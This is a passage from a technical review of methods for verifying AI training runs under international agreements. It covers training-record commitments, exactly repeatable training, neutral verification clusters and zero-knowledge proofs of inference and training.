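In reinforcement learning, an operator cannot commit to all the training data in advance, because the data consists largely of the model's own attempts at tasks, and the weights that will produce those attempts do not exist yet. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend the method to this case. The operator could still commit in advance to the tasks, the scoring code and the random seeds, and then to each batch of attempts before training on it. This gives weaker protection, because the operator commits to each batch already knowing how the run has gone so far.

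The attempts are also hard to repeat. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and then everything the model writes after it. The verifier could repeat the weight updates using the recorded attempts, and separately test whether the model was likely to have written them. It needs this test because generating the attempts can take most of a run's compute.

The verifier also benefits because the operator has to commit to its record without knowing how the verifier will test it. Shavit suggests that verifiers build secret collections of tests, and points out that the IAEA does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A skilled forger could perhaps beat any single test, but may not want to risk failing one it has never seen.

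### Removing the numerical noise

A forger can hide small changes within the tolerance ε. If repeating the training gave exactly the same bits, the verifier could compare hashes instead. Researchers have found several ways to make training repeat exactly, but most slow down the original run.

*Verde* (2025) describes a 2024 method that computes in higher precision, rounds the results, and records any rounding decision that could have gone either way. Anyone who repeats the training with the same rounding decisions gets an identical result. Training GPT-2 this way took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The version with 1.5 billion weights produced 18 megabytes of rounding data per update, which would total 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 updates. *Verde*'s own method needs no such data, but training a Llama model with a billion weights took 1.6 times as long with it.

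These overheads are high because they apply to the whole of every run. Repeating 22 segments out of 1,000 adds only 2.2 percent to the computation.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports a much lower overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for exactly repeatable training of a seven-billion-weight model on eight H100s. That setup did not split individual layers across chips, which is the hardest case. Splitting layers makes the chips exchange data, and the settings that make those exchanges repeatable reduce the links' bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. The paper proposes a custom program to avoid this loss.

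Another approach, *TAO* (2025), keeps the chip's normal arithmetic but allows less noise by setting a separate tolerance for each kind of operation. The tolerances come from mathematical limits on rounding error and from measurements on real hardware. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to a single operation, which takes little compute to check. If they could halve the disputed part each round, they would find one operation among a million in 20 rounds. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that a committee has to rule on differences outside the usual range, so both sides would have to trust the committee.

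The most promising recent result is *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), which adds no overhead to training. The researchers worked out how Nvidia's matrix units round numbers and in what order they add them, so their software can repeat a GPU's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPU's exactly in every test, across three generations of chips and three number formats.

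An exact match on an ordinary processor would spare the verifier from needing a fast AI chip that it can't fully trust. But ordinary processors are far too slow to repeat long segments of a large run, so the method is better suited to settling disputes over a few operations. The tests didn't include Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, and a complete training run has other sources of noise, such as sums across many chips.

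### Checking a record without seeing it

Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier receives the full record, but acknowledge that a practical version would have to keep it confidential.

Shavit's solution is a neutral cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The verifier supplies the hashes and the operator supplies the data behind them. The cluster confirms that they match and reruns the chosen segments of training. It can also check directly whether the run followed the rule, for example by adding up the run's FLOP or testing the finished model's abilities. It outputs only "pass" or "fail", and a failure starts an investigation.

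If a site with 100,000 H100s trained models all the time and the verifier repeated 2.2 percent of the work, the neutral cluster would need about 2,200 H100s. That is enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks, so someone would have to audit the neutral cluster too. Even a cluster for occasional checks would need at least 200 H100s just to hold a trillion-weight model, because training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, including the optimiser's state. Shavit also suggests a separate cluster for each type of chip, to avoid compatibility problems.

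The operator could do some of this work instead. Shavit suggests the verifier could ask for extra details that only someone with the true record could easily provide, such as several more checkpoints within one segment, each with a lower error than the last. The operator would recompute them in its own datacenter. A neutral cluster would still have to check the answers, but it could be much smaller.

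A verifier that could write any test could learn a lot from many "pass" or "fail" answers, even though each one reveals very little. For example, it could test whether the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, is above the midpoint of its possible range, and then halve the range with each new test. After 20 answers, it would know the learning rate to within a millionth of the original range.

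An operator will therefore want to read each test before it runs, which conflicts with keeping the tests secret. The verifier could reveal a test after the operator has handed over the hashes, when it is too late to change the record. But the operator would then know about that test when writing its next record. The two sides could also agree that the cluster will report a single result for a whole set of tests.

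Rival states may never find a cluster that both of them trust. Cankaya's secure evaluation environment, the sealed room with three separately trusted computers, avoids this problem. Repeating the chosen segments on all three would triple the compute needed, from 2.2 to 6.6 percent of the original compute in the same example. The check would have to compare the three computers' verdicts instead of their exact weights, unless the operator had removed the noise.

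Cankaya proposes withholding the claimed answer from the fast chips. Doing this with training records requires an extra precaution, because the end of one segment is the start of the next. A chip that repeated the later segment first would have received the answer to the earlier one as its starting point. The two sides could prevent this by sending neighbouring segments to different chips.

### Records for small runs

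Operators would have to document all their training, including the many short experiments that researchers usually throw away, because without a record the verifier can't tell whether a snapshot came from a legal experiment or a prohibited run. Shavit calls for other ways to prove that a chip took part only in a short run.

The operator can limit the burden of keeping records because it knows when its chips take snapshots. At Shavit's rate, a job that uses eight H100s for one hour has about a 3 percent chance of producing a snapshot. If it produces none, the operator could delete its records as soon as it finishes, unless another rule requires keeping them. Small jobs are also easy to test, since the verifier can repeat the whole job and the operator may not need to save any intermediate checkpoints.

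Cloud companies have a harder problem because their customers hold the code and data. A customer might delete its files, go out of business or refuse to cooperate, leaving the cloud company with a snapshot it can't explain. Contracts would have to require customers to keep their records or give the cloud company encrypted copies.

### Proofs instead of repetition

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a neutral cluster. Such a proof lets anyone confirm that a computation gave the claimed result without seeing its private inputs. The operator would generate the proof on its own machines, and the verifier would check it on an ordinary computer. In 2023, Shavit considered these proofs too slow for long training runs of models with billions of weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a later estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would multiply its cost by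 about 500,000.

Proving inference now takes much less computation than it used to. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One H100 could prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check.

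FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to run the same model, or about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A verifier could reduce this overhead by asking for proofs of only a few answers. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the system produces proofs after the model has answered, so the verifier could choose past answers at random. Proving one answer in a thousand would add 7 to 9 percent to the operator's computing. But FlashProve can't yet handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which rules out many ordinary conversations.

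Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They could support a rule that allows only inference on most chips, but they don't prove anything about how a model was trained. Adapting the system to training would be difficult, partly because the operator has to commit to the model's weights before proving anything. The commitment takes about 39 minutes, which is reasonable for a finished model that will answer millions of requests. In training, the weights change at every update, so repeating the commitment for 100,000 updates would take about 2,700 days of machine time, not counting the proofs of the training itself.

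Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have published the most detailed plan for proving training:

1. Before training, the operator publishes a hash that commits it to the model's design, the data, the starting weights and a maximum number of FLOP.
2. During training, the chips hash some of their intermediate results at every update. Network taps or specialised network cards hash the traffic between servers.
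3. The auditor picks an update and some random numbers from its results.
4. The operator repeats the update on its own GPUs and proves that those numbers are correct and match the earlier hashes.
5. The proof includes a running total of FLOP. If the total exceeds the maximum, the operator can't produce a valid proof.

The proof is practical because it covers only the selected numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that checking 4,605 numbers would miss an error affecting at least 1 percent of the results only once in 10^20 attempts. But if only 0.01 percent of the results were false, the same check would find a false one about 37 percent of the time.

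The scheme would add an estimated 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, excluding the cost of generating the proofs. The operator would have to keep a copy of the weights from every recent update, and 100 copies take up 81 terabytes. If each update took five seconds, those 100 copies would cover only about eight minutes of training. To let the auditor pick any update in the run, the operator would have to save far more copies or be able to recreate them exactly.

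So far this is only a design, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They think a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, which would mean mid-2029. The biggest risk is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with even a million weights. They presumably mean a proof of the arithmetic GPUs actually use, because they also cite proofs of training for models with tens of millions of weights, where the numbers were first converted to a simpler format. The design also doesn't yet cover much of today's frontier training, including reinforcement learning, runs across several datacenters, and models like Llama 4 Maverick that use only some of their weights for each token.

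Research on verifying inference is ahead of research on verifying training. Over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how to verify AI development, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists evidence about training, including how much computing it used, as a direction for future work. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying too heavily on inference checks. Lui considers training verification arguably more demanding, but notes that it would let some training continue under an agreement. David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December overview of the field, that none of the technical tools are ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would probably have to shut datacenters down and rely on inspectors and satellites to make sure they stayed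 off.
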